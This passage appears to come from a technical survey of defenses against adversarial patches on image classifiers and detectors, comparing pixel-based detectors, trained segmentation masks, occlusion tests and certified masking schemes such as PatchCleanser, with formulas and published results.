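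Whether a decoy can hide a patch from STRAP-ViT depends on the selection rule. If the reference comes from clean images, the rest of the image can't affect a square's score before the first attention layer. A decoy elsewhere therefore doesn't change the patch's score, and a threshold that flagged the patch without the decoy will still flag it. If the reference comes from the same image, a small decoy shifts the average over 196 tokens only slightly, so the result should be almost the same.

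A fixed K is much easier to defeat. With K = 4, a 32-by-32 decoy aligned with the grid takes all four places if each of its four tokens has a higher divergence than the patch. The decoy doesn't need to attract attention or influence the label. A square of strange texture might be enough, and the attacker could check its score using only the network's first linear map. Raising K to 8 would leave places for the patch, but it would also change more tokens in clean images.

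In a network that averages its features, a decoy can mislead a detector that marks only the longest vector. If the decoy's vectors are long but at right angles to the weight vectors of the true and the wrong class, they add nothing to either score, and the patch keeps its full effect. The alarm would still go off, because the decoy itself is abnormally long. The decoy would also slightly weaken norm clipping. If 48 vectors have length 10 and a decoy adds one of length 100, the average rises from 10 to 11.8, which raises the limit that clipping sets for the patch by 18%.

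A decoy should work less well against Z-Mask, which can mask several regions. If the patch and the decoy both exceed the thresholds, Z-Mask masks both, and the main drawback is that it hides more of the real picture. To escape the mask, the attacker has to lower the activations that the harmful patch itself causes.

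## Looking for the patch in the pixels

A detector can also compute its score from the image alone, before the attacked network runs, so the score doesn't depend on the attention weights. A decoy that draws attention away from the harmful patch doesn't change the patch's pixels, so a detector that found the patch without the decoy will usually still find it. The same detector can protect a ViT, a convolutional network or a model whose weights the defender can't see. The STRAP-ViT defense by Chattopadhyay and colleagues is only partly independent of the network, because its scores depend on the network's learned map from pixels to tokens.

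A pixel detector looks for regions that seem out of place in a photograph, but pixels alone don't show how a region influences the network. The detector may flag a harmless poster, and it can miss a harmful region that looks ordinary.

### Sharp changes between neighbouring pixels

Patches often look like coloured noise, with brightness that jumps from one pixel to the next. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, built a defense, LGS, on this observation. At each pixel, LGS measures how fast the brightness changes in the horizontal direction a and the vertical direction b, then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1 within the image:

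$$\|\nabla x\| = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial a}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial b}\right)^2}, \qquad g = \frac{\|\nabla x\| - \min\|\nabla x\|}{\max\|\nabla x\| - \min\|\nabla x\|}$$

LGS divides this map into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels. It keeps the values of g in blocks whose average exceeds 0.1 and sets them to zero elsewhere. It then multiplies each pixel by 1 − λg, with λg capped at 1. Although the method's name refers to smoothing, this step darkens the sharpest details in the suspicious blocks. With λ = 2.3, a pixel with g = 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness, and any pixel with g above 0.43 turns black.

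Naseer and colleagues tested LGS on ImageNet with the Inception v3 network and LaVAN patches near the edge of the image. The table gives accuracy, with JPEG compression for comparison.

| Defense | No attack | 42-pixel patch (2%) | 52-pixel patch (3%) | 60-pixel patch (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.61% | 11.00% | 2.79% | 0.78% |
| LGS, λ = 1.5 | 72.72% | 67.68% | 64.13% | 55.67% |
| LGS, λ = 2.3 | 71.05% | 70.90% | 69.84% | 69.37% |
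| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.04% | 45.00% | 33.72% | 22.04% |

The stronger setting makes accuracy almost independent of patch size, but it lowers accuracy on clean images by 4.6 points, because fur, foliage and lettering also have sharp details.

These attackers didn't take LGS into account. An attacker who does can use BPDA (Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation), which runs the defense normally but replaces it with a simple differentiable function when computing gradients. Naseer and colleagues reported that LGS resisted BPDA far better than the other defenses they tried, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the finding. A 2021 test on object detection contradicts it. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues placed 100-by-100-pixel patches in photographs from COCO, a standard set of everyday scenes. LGS raised mean average precision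 (mAP) from 14.4% to 35.2% when the attacker ignored it, but only to 15.9% when the attacker used BPDA. JPEG compression and ordinary blurring did slightly better, at 18.0% and 17.5%.

An attacker can also make the patch smooth. In *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021) added a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels to the attack's objective. They tested the patches on a YOLOv3 object detector with INRIA, a set of photographs of people. After 100 optimization steps, smooth patches reduced the undefended detector's mAP to 1.7%, while ordinary patches reduced it to 0%. With LGS, mAP was 73.3% under ordinary patches and 58.5% under smooth ones. Chiang and colleagues computed these patches without running LGS, so an attack that included it might have lowered mAP further.

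An attacker can also evade LGS by exploiting its rescaling step, which makes the threshold relative to the sharpest edge in the image. Suppose a patch has an average brightness change of 30 and the largest change anywhere in the image is 150. The patch scores 0.2, twice the threshold of 0.1. If the attacker adds a tiny black-and-white mark elsewhere with a change of 350, the patch's score drops to 0.086 and LGS leaves it unchanged. A fixed scale based on clean images would avoid this problem.

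### How many grey values a window contains

DetectViT computes entropy over attention weights. A pixel detector can compute it over grey values instead, to measure how varied a window is, whatever the arrangement of its pixels. If $p_k$ is the share of pixels with grey value k, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_{k=0}^{255} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The table shows four possible windows of 16 by 16 pixels, which is 256 pixels each.

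| Window | Grey values | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Even grey wall | One value | 0 bits |
| Fine checkerboard | Two values, 128 pixels each | 1 bit |
| Gravel | 64 values, 4 pixels each | 6 bits |
| Maximum variety | 256 values, 1 pixel each | 8 bits |

Even random noise averages about 7.2 bits, not 8, in a window this small, because some values turn up several times and others not at all. A useful threshold therefore has to be below 7.2 bits. A threshold of 5.5 bits causes a false alarm on the gravel. Raising it to 7 bits avoids that, but misses any patch with 100 or fewer grey values, since its entropy can't exceed log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

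Entropy and the gradients used by Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) can catch different patches. A black-and-white checkerboard has very low entropy even though its neighbouring pixels differ as much as possible, while smooth shading through many greys has high entropy but only small differences between neighbouring pixels.

*Jedi* (Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues, 2023) uses entropy to locate and remove patches. *SpaNN* describes a version that also raises an alarm. This version computes the entropy around every pixel and sets a threshold based on these values and statistics from clean images. It discards values below the threshold, and an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, turns the remaining spots into more complete regions. The method then applies a second threshold and fills in the marked regions from their surroundings, a step called inpainting. It raises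 an alarm if inpainting changes the classifier's label.

This last check reduces false alarms from textures. If Jedi wrongly fills in some gravel beside a dog and the label is still "dog", the system raises no alarm. But the comparison requires running the classifier a second time, so this version no longer relies on pixels alone.

Tarchoun and colleagues report that Jedi detects 90% of patches on average across several benchmarks and recovers up to 94% of successful attacks, compared with 75% for LGS. They also say Jedi still detects patches optimized to look realistic, but detection rates were far lower in newer tests on natural-looking patches.

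### Outliers within a single image

A fixed entropy threshold doesn't adjust for how much detail a scene contains, so it is the same for a beach and a city street. Another approach cuts the image into pieces and looks for the ones least like the rest. *ODDR* (2023) does this with an isolation forest, a collection of decision trees that keep splitting the data until each piece is on its own. A piece unlike the others takes few splits to isolate. On ImageNet, the pieces found this way overlapped the true patch by up to 20% more than those found by DBSCAN, a clustering method.

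ODDR then simplifies the suspicious pieces without deleting them. This limits the damage when it marks a clean region by mistake, because the region keeps its main shapes and colours. Against AdvYOLO, a patch that hides people from object detectors, ODDR achieved an average precision of 82.14% on INRIA and 93.54% on CASIA, another set of images of people, compared with 21% and 84% for LGS. Chiang and colleagues measured a much higher 73.3% for LGS on INRIA with a different detector and attack, so readers can't assume that a defense's score in one study will hold in another.

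Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, adapted the approach to small devices such as the computers in cameras and robots. PatchBlock slides a 50-pixel window over the image and compares each resulting chunk P with its neighbours N, using their mutual information:

$$I(P;N) = \sum_{u,v} p(u,v)\,\log\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}$$

Here u and v are pixel values in the chunk and its neighbours. The sum is zero when u and v are independent. Chunks that overlap a patch tend to have abnormally high sums. Comparing each chunk only with its neighbours instead of the whole image cut this step from about 250 to 60 milliseconds on a laptop.

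PatchBlock ranks the chunks with an isolation forest, whose splits are chosen to separate unusual values quickly. It treats the most unusual 1% of chunks as the patch. It then uses singular value decomposition to break each of these chunks into simple patterns and keeps the strongest ones, which preserve 85–90% of the information.

| Model | No attack | Brown and colleagues' patch | Same patch, PatchBlock |
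|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 75.4% | 0.45% | 62.05% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.45% | 3.0% | 68.65% |
| ViT | 83.85% | 0.0% | 77.90% |

On 1,000 ImageNet images, ResNet-50 reached 53.86% accuracy with LGS and 59.6% with norm clipping. PatchBlock took 0.317 seconds per image, compared with 0.431 for ODDR and 1.133 for Jedi.

Against LaVAN patches, the ViT scored 73.1% and 72.85% on two devices but 83.20% on a third. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute differences between devices to random sampling of test images, but they put that effect at about 1%, which is too small to explain a gap of about 10 percentage points.

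PatchBlock always selects a fixed share of chunks, so it has the same weaknesses as STRAP-ViT with a fixed K. It selects chunks even in a clean image, so a selection doesn't indicate an attack, and a decoy with strange texture could take up the 1% in place of the patch. The paper reports no false positive rate and no test against an adaptive attack.

### Training a network to mark the patch

Detectors that use a formula such as entropy rely on a fixed assumption about what a patch looks like. A segmentation network can instead learn this from example images, which are easy to label because whoever pastes in a patch knows exactly which pixels it covers.

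Liu and colleagues built their defense, Segment and Complete (SAC), around U-Net, a network that returns a probability for every pixel. They first generated 55,000 images with 100-by-100-pixel patches optimized against an object detector and trained the U-Net to mark the patches. They then optimized new patches to make the U-Net mark the wrong pixels, and trained it on those too. This second stage needs neither object labels nor the object detector.

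Pixels with a probability above 0.5 form a first mask, which may have holes or miss an edge. If the patch is a square with sides of s pixels, SAC completes the mask by considering every possible position of such a square. It covers the whole square Q wherever

$$\frac{d(\hat{M}, Q)}{s^2} \le \gamma$$

where $\hat{M}$ is the first mask and d counts the pixels on which the two disagree. If the first mask satisfies this inequality for the true patch, the completed mask is certain to cover the patch entirely.

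For example, suppose the U-Net marks a 100-by-100 patch correctly except for the five rightmost columns. Its mask then differs from the true one on 500 of 10,000 pixels, or 5%. With γ = 10%, SAC covers the true square and also squares shifted up to seven pixels to the left or two to the right, because they differ from the U-Net's mask by no more than 10%. The final mask removes the whole patch and a thin border of clean image. When the patch size is unknown, SAC tries several sizes and combines the results, starting with a small γ and increasing it only if no square fits. For patches of unknown shape, it also keeps the U-Net's mask.

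On COCO, most of the robustness came from the training against the U-Net, while on xView, a dataset of aerial and satellite images, most came from shape completion. The table gives mAP under adaptive attacks with 100-by-100-pixel patches.

| Defense | COCO | xView |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 5.3% |
| U-Net trained on ready-made patches | 18.7% | 11.1% |
| Plus training on patches aimed at the U-Net | 40.5% | 15.4% |
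| Plus shape completion | 44.0% | 22.1% |

Without an attack, the full defense scored 49.0% on COCO and 27.2% on xView, the same as with no defense. SAC also reduced the success rate of printed patches in APRICOT, a set of real photographs, from 7.97% to 2.17%. For that test, Liu and colleagues trained the U-Net on other APRICOT photographs.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues developed a similar defense, *PatchZero*, at about the same time. Their network marks the patch's pixels, expands the mask slightly and fills it with the average colour of the data set. They also train it in two stages, first on patches optimized only against the classifier, then on patches optimized against both the classifier and the patch detector. The joint attack comes second because an untrained detector would give the attacker misleading gradients.

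The results below are classification accuracies. RESISC-45 contains aerial and satellite images. Masked PGD could set the patch's pixels freely, whereas Masked AutoPGD could change each pixel by at most 30% of the brightness range.

| Data set and patch size | Attack | No defense | PatchZero, attacker ignores it | PatchZero, adaptive attacker | Perfect mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2% | Masked PGD | 14.35% | 75.60% | 55.46% | 81.42% |
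| ImageNet, 2% | Masked AutoPGD | 9.40% | 76.80% | 70.02% | 81.34% |
| RESISC-45, 9% | Masked PGD | 3.0% | 87.5% | 81.2% | 87.8% |
| RESISC-45, 9% | Masked AutoPGD | 1.7% | 85.0% | 76.4% | 87.2% |

Xu and colleagues found that PatchCleanser kept 64.30% accuracy against Masked PGD on ImageNet when it was given the patch size. PatchZero was more accurate than that against a non-adaptive attacker but less accurate against an adaptive one. PatchZero processed the 50,000 validation images in 12 minutes, while PatchCleanser took 758.

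Missing even a few patch pixels may substantially reduce accuracy. On RESISC-45, the detector found 99.8% of the patch pixels made by ordinary Masked AutoPGD and 98.8% of those made by the adaptive version, yet accuracy fell from 85.0% to 76.4%. Xu and colleagues suspect that missed pixels at the border of the patch are partly responsible.

Adversarial pixel masking, the defense that Chiang and colleagues compared with LGS, learns from the object detector it protects. Its masking network, MaskNet, gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1 and multiplies the pixel by that number. Chiang and colleagues train MaskNet to mask images so that the detector finds the right objects, while an attacker with access to both networks optimizes the patches. This training doesn't use labels for the patch's location. Once trained, MaskNet takes only pixels as input.

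On COCO, with 80-by-80-pixel patches and 30 attack steps, the defense raised mAP from 26.1% to 46.8%, close to the undefended detector's 52.3% on clean images. Smooth patches gave only slightly lower mAP than ordinary ones in the same test, 46.3% compared with 46.6%, because training had included both kinds.

The INRIA results look even better, but the test has a flaw. Chiang and colleagues put every patch on a person and also retrained the object detector, so it may have learned that a blacked-out square means a person. With the retrained detector, mAP was 87.8% on clean images, 88.3% after 100 attack steps and 92.2% with patches of random noise. Their results with the detector's weights fixed are a safer guide to what masking achieves. In that test, mAP was 83.0% on clean images, 82.0% after 30 attack steps and 84.7% with noise patches.

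### Patches that look like pictures

Most of these tests used patches that resemble noise, but an attacker can instead optimize a patch that looks like a flower or a cartoon character. *False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well existing defenses find such patches on people in INRIA photographs. A patch counted as found if the defense's mask covered at least half of it. The paper also measured the share of each mask's pixels that lay outside the patch.

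| Patch | Defense | Patches found | Marked pixels outside the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivysaur (a cartoon character) | SAC | 0.43% | 7.03% |
| | Jedi | 7.14% | 75.42% |
| | SATED | 64.72% | 3.70% |
| Flower | SAC | 4.11% | 3.44% |
| | Jedi | 5.19% | 80.06% |
| | SATED | 84.82% | 1.35% |
| P1 | SAC | 1.33% | 3.72% |
| | Jedi | 0.27% | 59.40% |
| | SATED | 81.36% | 0.48% |

SAC and Jedi missed nearly all of these patches. SAC's network was trained on noisy patches, which these didn't resemble. Jedi marks areas of high entropy, and entropy was apparently higher in other parts of the scene, so most of what it marked was clean. None of the defenses helped the YOLOv8 object detector much on P1, where its mAP was 68.5% without a defense, 69.9% with SAC, 68.6% with Jedi and 68.1% with LGS.

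SATED, Jing and colleagues' own method, uses a vision-language model to find regions that don't belong in the scene, then a segmentation model to outline them. It raised the same mAP to 90.6%. Jing and colleagues say an adaptive attack had almost no effect on SATED but give no numbers.

These results are hard to reconcile with Jedi's reported 90% detection rate. Differences between the patches explain part of the gap, since all the defenses detected every noise patch in a separate test on street scenes by Jing and colleagues. But Tarchoun and colleagues also claim success against realistic patches, and Jing and colleagues tested the older defenses as competitors to their own. An independent test with Jedi's thresholds tuned to these photographs would help resolve the discrepancy.

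The street scenes also show that marking too much of an image can do more damage than the attack when a system needs the rest of the image. The task was to label every pixel. With the smaller patches, which measured 150 by 300 pixels, the model's mean IoU was 55.41% without a defense. Jedi found every patch but lowered the score to 51.72%, while SAC raised it to 58.49%.

### Faint patches and matching backgrounds

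Faint patches such as IAP's are difficult to detect, as pictures are, because their pixel statistics stay close to those of the original image. Liu and colleagues trained SAC on patches with unlimited pixel changes, then tested it on patches with smaller and smaller changes. SAC became less effective as the patches faded, but it still performed considerably better than no defense. They suggest training on fainter patches for better protection.

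PatchZero's results support that advice. Xu and colleagues trained the detector on one attack at a time and tested it on the others. The Masked Carlini-Wagner attack makes subtler patches than Masked AutoPGD. A detector trained on the subtler patches kept 80.72% accuracy against Masked AutoPGD, almost as much as the 81.13% for one trained on that attack. A detector trained on Masked AutoPGD kept only 66.97% accuracy against Masked Carlini-Wagner, compared with 77.41% for one trained on that attack.

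A detector can also do worse when patches differ in position or shape from those it was trained on. Chiang and colleagues trained MaskNet on square patches in the middle of each person. Its mAP fell from 88.6% to 81.7% when they moved the patches to the bottom of the person, and to 81.0% when they made the patches rectangular.

A background with a similar texture can hide even a strongly textured patch. In one case, PatchZero's detector missed a patch for this reason. An attacker who can choose where to place the patch could look for such a background, which would also make the patch hard to detect with an entropy or outlier test.

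## Masking regions and watching the prediction

Attention weights, token statistics and pixel textures are indirect evidence about which region causes an error. A detector can test a region directly by covering it, running the network again and checking whether the answer changes. Write ŷ for the label that the network gives to image x, s for its score for that label, and $x_{-R}$ for the image with region R covered. The influence of the region is

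$$I(R) = s_{\hat y}(x) - s_{\hat y}(x_{-R})$$

A large positive value means the label depended on the contents of R. A decoy that only draws attention has a low value, because the wrong label remains when the detector covers the decoy. In the earlier example with four tokens, this measure picks out token 2.

Testing each region requires another run of the network. The choice of filling can also affect the prediction, since the network processes a grey square or a block of noise like any other part of the picture.

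### Why one changed answer proves little

Masking part of an image can change the network's prediction even when nobody has attacked the image. For example, covering a dog's head can remove the label "dog". PatchCleanser, the certified defense by Xiang and colleagues, certifies a test image only if the network keeps the correct label under every pair of masks from a fixed set. On ImageNet, its clean accuracy was 83.9% and its certified accuracy was 62.1%, so for about 22% of the unattacked images, the defense gave the correct answer even though at least one pair of masks made the network predict the wrong label.

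The risk depends on the image. Xiang and colleagues certified a larger share of images with large objects, since a mask can hide a small object completely. They certified every test image of a hamster but only 4% of those of Appenzeller dogs, presumably because masking one distinctive marking can make the model mistake the dog for a similar breed.

If masking a region changes the predicted label, the region mattered to the prediction, but it was not necessarily malicious. Each of the methods below needs further evidence to distinguish an adversarial patch from an ordinary feature, such as a dog's head.

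### Moving the suspect region to other images

SentiNet, by Chou and colleagues, pastes the suspect region onto other photographs and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. A reusable toaster patch changes the prediction to "toaster" on almost any photograph, while an ordinary region, such as a dog's head pasted into the corner of a street scene, rarely changes it to "dog".

To find the region, SentiNet computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted label and keeps the area where the values exceed 15% of the map's maximum. This area can include the real object as well as the patch. SentiNet therefore cuts the image into segments, classifies each one, and takes the two most confident labels other than the predicted one. It computes a map for each of these labels and subtracts each map from the original area, which leaves smaller candidate regions.

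SentiNet then pastes each candidate region onto a set of clean images, 100 in the tests, and counts how many the network gives the suspect label. A large region could change many labels just by hiding what is underneath, so SentiNet repeats the test with noise in place of the region's contents and records the network's average confidence. The table gives invented values for three cases.

| Pasted region | Images that take its label | Average confidence with noise | Interpretation |
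|---|---|---|---|
| Small toaster patch | 95 of 100 | 0.90 | Attack |
| Dog's head | 5 of 100 | 0.85 | Ordinary object |
| Car that fills most of the frame | 90 of 100 | 0.20 | Ordinary object that hides the others |

SentiNet sets its detection threshold without examples of attacks. It plots the two numbers for clean images, fits a curve along the edge of the points, and flags any image that lies too far outside the curve.

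| Attack | Task | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger added by changing weights | Face recognition | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Trigger added through training data | Road signs | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial patch | ImageNet | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Two adversarial patches | ImageNet | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| Printed adversarial patch | Video of a banana | 93.7% | 9.8% |

The patches in the single-patch ImageNet test covered about 25% of the image, so the results provide little evidence about patches that cover 2%. Chou and colleagues attribute the weak result on road signs to the road-sign network's coarse Grad-CAM maps.

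SentiNet can only test a region that Grad-CAM has found. Chou and colleagues tried to exploit this dependence. They optimized noise in one corner of the image to make the Grad-CAM map light up in another, but the bright area stayed near the noise. They also optimized patches to cause an error without showing up on the map, and at best about 10% of attempts achieved both. In Dutta and Zhang's later results, however, the peak of the map lay outside their faint patches in more than half of cases.

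The misdirection test also allowed the attacker only one region. If the attacker added a separate decoy, SentiNet might paste the decoy onto the 100 clean images, detect no change in their labels, and pass the attacked image as clean. A decoy that draws attention doesn't necessarily brighten the Grad-CAM map, so this attack needs its own test.

### Measuring how far the label falls

Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples*, cover the suspect region in the original image and measure how far the predicted label drops in the network's ranking of all labels. If a patch is the only reason for the label "toaster", covering it might drop "toaster" from first place to three-hundredth, while covering a dog's ear might leave "dog" in first or second place. This test doesn't require the attack to work on other images. Adversarial glasses, for example, may make a face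 recognition system misidentify only one person, in which case pasting them onto other faces would not expose the attack.

TaintRadar also begins with a gradient map. It finds the region that raises the predicted label and suppresses the others, then fills that region with noise. On a clean image of a dog, the region may cover most of the dog, so the label would also fall a long way and cause a false alarm. TaintRadar avoids many of these false alarms by narrowing the region before the final test.

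After filling the region, it picks the K labels whose scores rose most, which are the labels that the region had been suppressing. It computes a separate map of the area that suppresses each one and keeps only the overlap:

$$R^* = \bigcap_{l=1}^{K} R_l, \qquad \text{flag the image if } \operatorname{rank}_{\hat y}(x_{-R^*}) - 1 > \Delta R$$

A patch suppresses nearly all other labels from the same small area, so the maps overlap there. In a photograph of a dog, the ears may count against "bear" and the tail against "fox", so the overlap is small and covering it barely changes the prediction. Li and colleagues choose K and ΔR on clean images to target a false positive rate of 6%. For ImageNet they use K = 9 and ΔR = 2, so the label has to fall to fourth place or lower for the image to be flagged.

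The TaintRadar paper compares its method with the same researchers' reproduction of SentiNet, using patches placed in the bottom right corner of ImageNet photographs. The table gives true positive rates for patches of one medium size that were optimized on different numbers of images.

| Images used to optimize the patch | SentiNet | TaintRadar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.28% | 97.95% |
| 4 | 99.48% | 99.74% |
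| 16 | 100% | 97.94% |

TaintRadar flagged 6.25% of clean images and SentiNet about 4%. SentiNet did slightly better than TaintRadar on the patch that generalized best and clearly worse on the patch made from a single image. For patches in random positions, the published results repeat SentiNet's figures under two attack settings. This looks like a copying error, so the results for the fixed position are safer to use.

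TaintRadar detected 73.42% of attacks that used adversarial glasses, while SentiNet detected 0.72%. TaintRadar did worse on glasses than on ImageNet patches partly because the area around the eyes also matters for recognizing an unaltered face. In a video test with a printed patch, TaintRadar flagged 88.63% of attacked frames and 0.17% of clean ones. It added about 79 milliseconds per image, compared with 7.73 seconds for SentiNet on the same machine.

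An informed attacker can choose a target label that the network already ranks highly for the clean image. If removing the patch moves that label only from first place to second, the drop is too small to trigger the alarm. TaintRadar detected 68.44% of such attacks when Li and colleagues built each attack for a single kind of object, and 91.78% when they built attacks to work on many kinds. They also tried to move the gradient map away from the patch, but the success rate of these attacks stayed below 10% with the defense in place. As with SentiNet, these attacks did not include a separate decoy.

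### Removing squares at random

A defense that removes parts of the image at random doesn't need a saliency map. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (Doan, Lao and colleagues) looks for backdoor triggers by cutting the image into a grid and either dropping some of the squares or shuffling them all.

Dropping squares from an image disrupts an attack with a small local trigger much more than it disrupts the ordinary prediction. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, the ViT's accuracy on clean images fell only slightly when almost half of the image was removed, while the trigger's success rate fell sharply after much less was removed. A label that keeps changing as squares are dropped is therefore suspicious. On convolutional networks, clean accuracy fell much faster and the triggers were harder to remove, so the test is worse at separating clean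 images from attacked ones.

For a trigger blended into the whole image, the sign of an attack is reversed, and a label that stays the same after shuffling is suspicious. Shuffling destroys the shape of an object such as a dog, so the model loses most of its correct predictions, but the faint trigger pattern survives in the pieces and still produces the attacker's label. Doan and colleagues use both tests so that the defender doesn't need to know which kind of trigger to expect.

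Random dropping works best when the trigger fits inside one square. If each trial drops 20% of the squares, such a trigger survives one trial with probability 0.8 and ten trials with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If a patch fills four squares and stops working only when all four are gone, a trial removes it with a probability of about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Dropping half the squares raises this to about 6%, but many networks can't recognize much in what remains. A larger patch may fail before all its squares are gone, so the real odds can be better.

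Huang and colleagues tested the combined defense under the name PatchProc. Its many false alarms in that test show that the margin for error on clean images is smaller than the averages suggest.

### Covering every possible position

A detector can also mask each part of the image in turn. If the masks are large enough and close enough together, at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it lies. The network then receives the same pixels as it would from the clean image under that mask, so the patch cannot affect that prediction. This method doesn't need saliency maps or attention weights to locate the patch.

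Masking can guarantee that some attacks are detected. Suppose the network labels a clean photograph "dog" under every mask. After an attacker adds a patch, at least one masked copy still gives "dog". If another copy gives "toaster", the predictions disagree and the system raises an alarm. If all the copies agree, the label must be "dog". The attacker therefore can't get a wrong label without causing a disagreement, whatever pixels the patch contains.

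Minority Reports, an earlier defense, uses disagreement among masked predictions in this way. Xiang and colleagues ran it with a ViT on ImageNet and found that its guarantee held for up to 74.3% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image area. The guarantee allows the system to raise an alarm instead of returning a label.

PatchCensor applies the same idea inside a ViT. It changes the attention masks, which control the tokens a layer can attend to, so that each run excludes a different region, and then compares the resulting labels. A 32-pixel patch touches at most three tokens in each direction, so some three-by-three window of tokens always contains it. On a 14-by-14 grid, this window has 12 × 12 = 144 positions. Excluding tokens avoids painting an artificial square on the image, but the excluded tokens may include attention sinks that the network needs.

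### Limiting what a patch can add

*PatchGuard*, which masks the strongest region of features for each class, aims to return the correct label and runs the network only once. Its proof starts from how few features a patch can reach. If each feature sees r pixels along one axis and neighbouring features lie t pixels apart, a patch with sides of p pixels can reach at most

$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{t} \right\rceil$$

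features along that axis. With r = 17 and t = 8, a 32-pixel patch reaches at most six, and so at most 36 in two dimensions.

The defense therefore masks a window of w by w features. Let C be the evidence for "toaster" outside the patch's window, and E the evidence that the patch creates inside it. The defense removes the window with the most evidence for "toaster", so it removes at least E and leaves at most C + E − E = C. A patch that adds 50 units of evidence for "toaster" gains the attacker nothing, because the defense removes either those 50 units or a window with even more.

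The patch can also erase evidence for the true class. If the defense counts negative evidence as zero, a patch can at most remove all the evidence for "dog" in its window. The defense then removes the strongest remaining window for "dog" as well. If the remaining evidence for "dog" exceeds C for every wrong class and every possible patch position, the defense can certify the image.

The proof depends on features that are each computed from a small part of the image, which makes them poor at recognizing objects. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, the better of two PatchGuard versions classified 54.6% of clean ImageNet images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 26.0% against a patch covering 2% of the image.

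### The masks in PatchCleanser

PatchCleanser masks pixels, so it works with any classifier, including one whose features see the whole image. The designer specifies the image size n, an estimate of the largest patch size p, and the number of mask positions k along each axis. The distance s between neighbouring masks and the width m of each mask follow from these:

$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n - p + 1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

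For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six positions per axis, the stride s is 193/6 rounded up, or 33, and the mask width m is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The last one starts at 160 instead of 165 so that it ends at the edge of the image.

The first mask covers pixels 0 to 63, so a 32-pixel patch that starts at pixel 32 fits entirely under it. A patch that starts at pixel 33 extends one pixel past that mask, but the next mask starts at pixel 33 and covers it. The later masks follow the same spacing, so every 32-pixel patch fits entirely under at least one mask.

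Six positions on each axis give 6 × 6 = 36 masks, the default in Xiang and colleagues' work. There are 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of different masks. The published certification procedure goes through all 36 × 36 = 1,296 ordered combinations, which include each pair twice and each mask combined with itself. Skipping the repeats would leave 630 + 36 = 666 images to test. Each mask hides about 8% of the picture, so two masks that don't overlap hide about 16%.

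### How two rounds of masking recover the label

PatchCleanser first runs the network on the 36 copies with one mask each. If all the predictions agree, it returns that label. If they disagree, it keeps each mask whose label differs from the most common one in place and adds every mask in the set in turn. If all the second-round predictions for a mask match that mask's first-round label, PatchCleanser returns that label. If no mask passes this test, it returns the most common label from the first round.

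The theorem by Xiang and colleagues requires the network to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs in which both masks are the same. The algorithm then returns the correct label whatever patch the attacker adds, as long as one mask can cover it completely.

Suppose the clean image meets this condition for "dog", and an attacker adds a patch to get "toaster". PatchCleanser could return "toaster" at any of its three exits, but the proof rules out each one:

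- All the first-round predictions can't be "toaster", because one mask covers the patch and gives "dog".
- A mask that leaves the patch visible and gives "toaster" can't pass the second round, because one of the added masks covers the patch and gives "dog".
- If "toaster" is the most common label in the first round, the mask over the patch is one of those that PatchCleanser tests further. All its second-round predictions are "dog", so the algorithm returns "dog" before it falls back on the most common label.

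The proof makes no assumption about the network's architecture, the patch's appearance or the attacker's method, so even an attacker who knows every detail of the defense can't overcome it on a certified image.

The certificate assumes a single patch no larger than the designer's estimate. It also requires the true label, because certifying an image means checking that every two-mask prediction on the clean image is correct. A photograph from a deployed camera has no such label, so it cannot be certified. The 62.1% figure comes from a labelled test set and is an estimate of how the system would perform on similar pictures.

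PatchCleanser can also serve as a detector. Disagreement among the first-round predictions signals a possible attack, and the mask that passes the second round gives the patch's approximate location. This location is coarse because a 64×64-pixel mask over a 32×32-pixel patch has an IoU of at most 25%. Some clean images also cause disagreement, so the false positive rate must be measured separately.

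### What the certificate costs in accuracy and time

The results below are for ImageNet and a square patch covering 2% of the image. Xiang and colleagues measured the times by processing one image at a time on one graphics card. They ran the two PatchCleanser settings on 5,000 images, so the results differ slightly from the main results of 83.9% and 62.1%. The two versions of PatchGuard use BagNet and De-randomized Smoothing, which both process small areas of the image.

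| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms |
| PatchGuard with De-randomized Smoothing | 43.6% | 15.7% | 4,918 ms |
| PatchCleanser with ViT, 4 masks | 82.7% | 44.3% | 79 ms |
| PatchCleanser with ViT, 36 masks | 83.8% | 62.2% | 672 ms |

The undefended ViT has 84.8% accuracy and takes 16.7 milliseconds. PatchCleanser with 36 masks loses only about one point of clean accuracy, but it takes 40 times as long. It runs faster with fewer masks, but each mask then has to be larger and hides more of the object.

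The 672-millisecond runtime is for clean images, on which the masks usually agree. An attacker who causes many disagreements could force PatchCleanser to run the model on all 666 masked images, which would take about 11 seconds at the ViT's normal speed. Xiang and colleagues also describe a faster second round that compares masks with different labels in pairs, so the number of runs grows linearly with the number of masks instead of quadratically. This version has the same certified accuracy and slightly lower clean accuracy.

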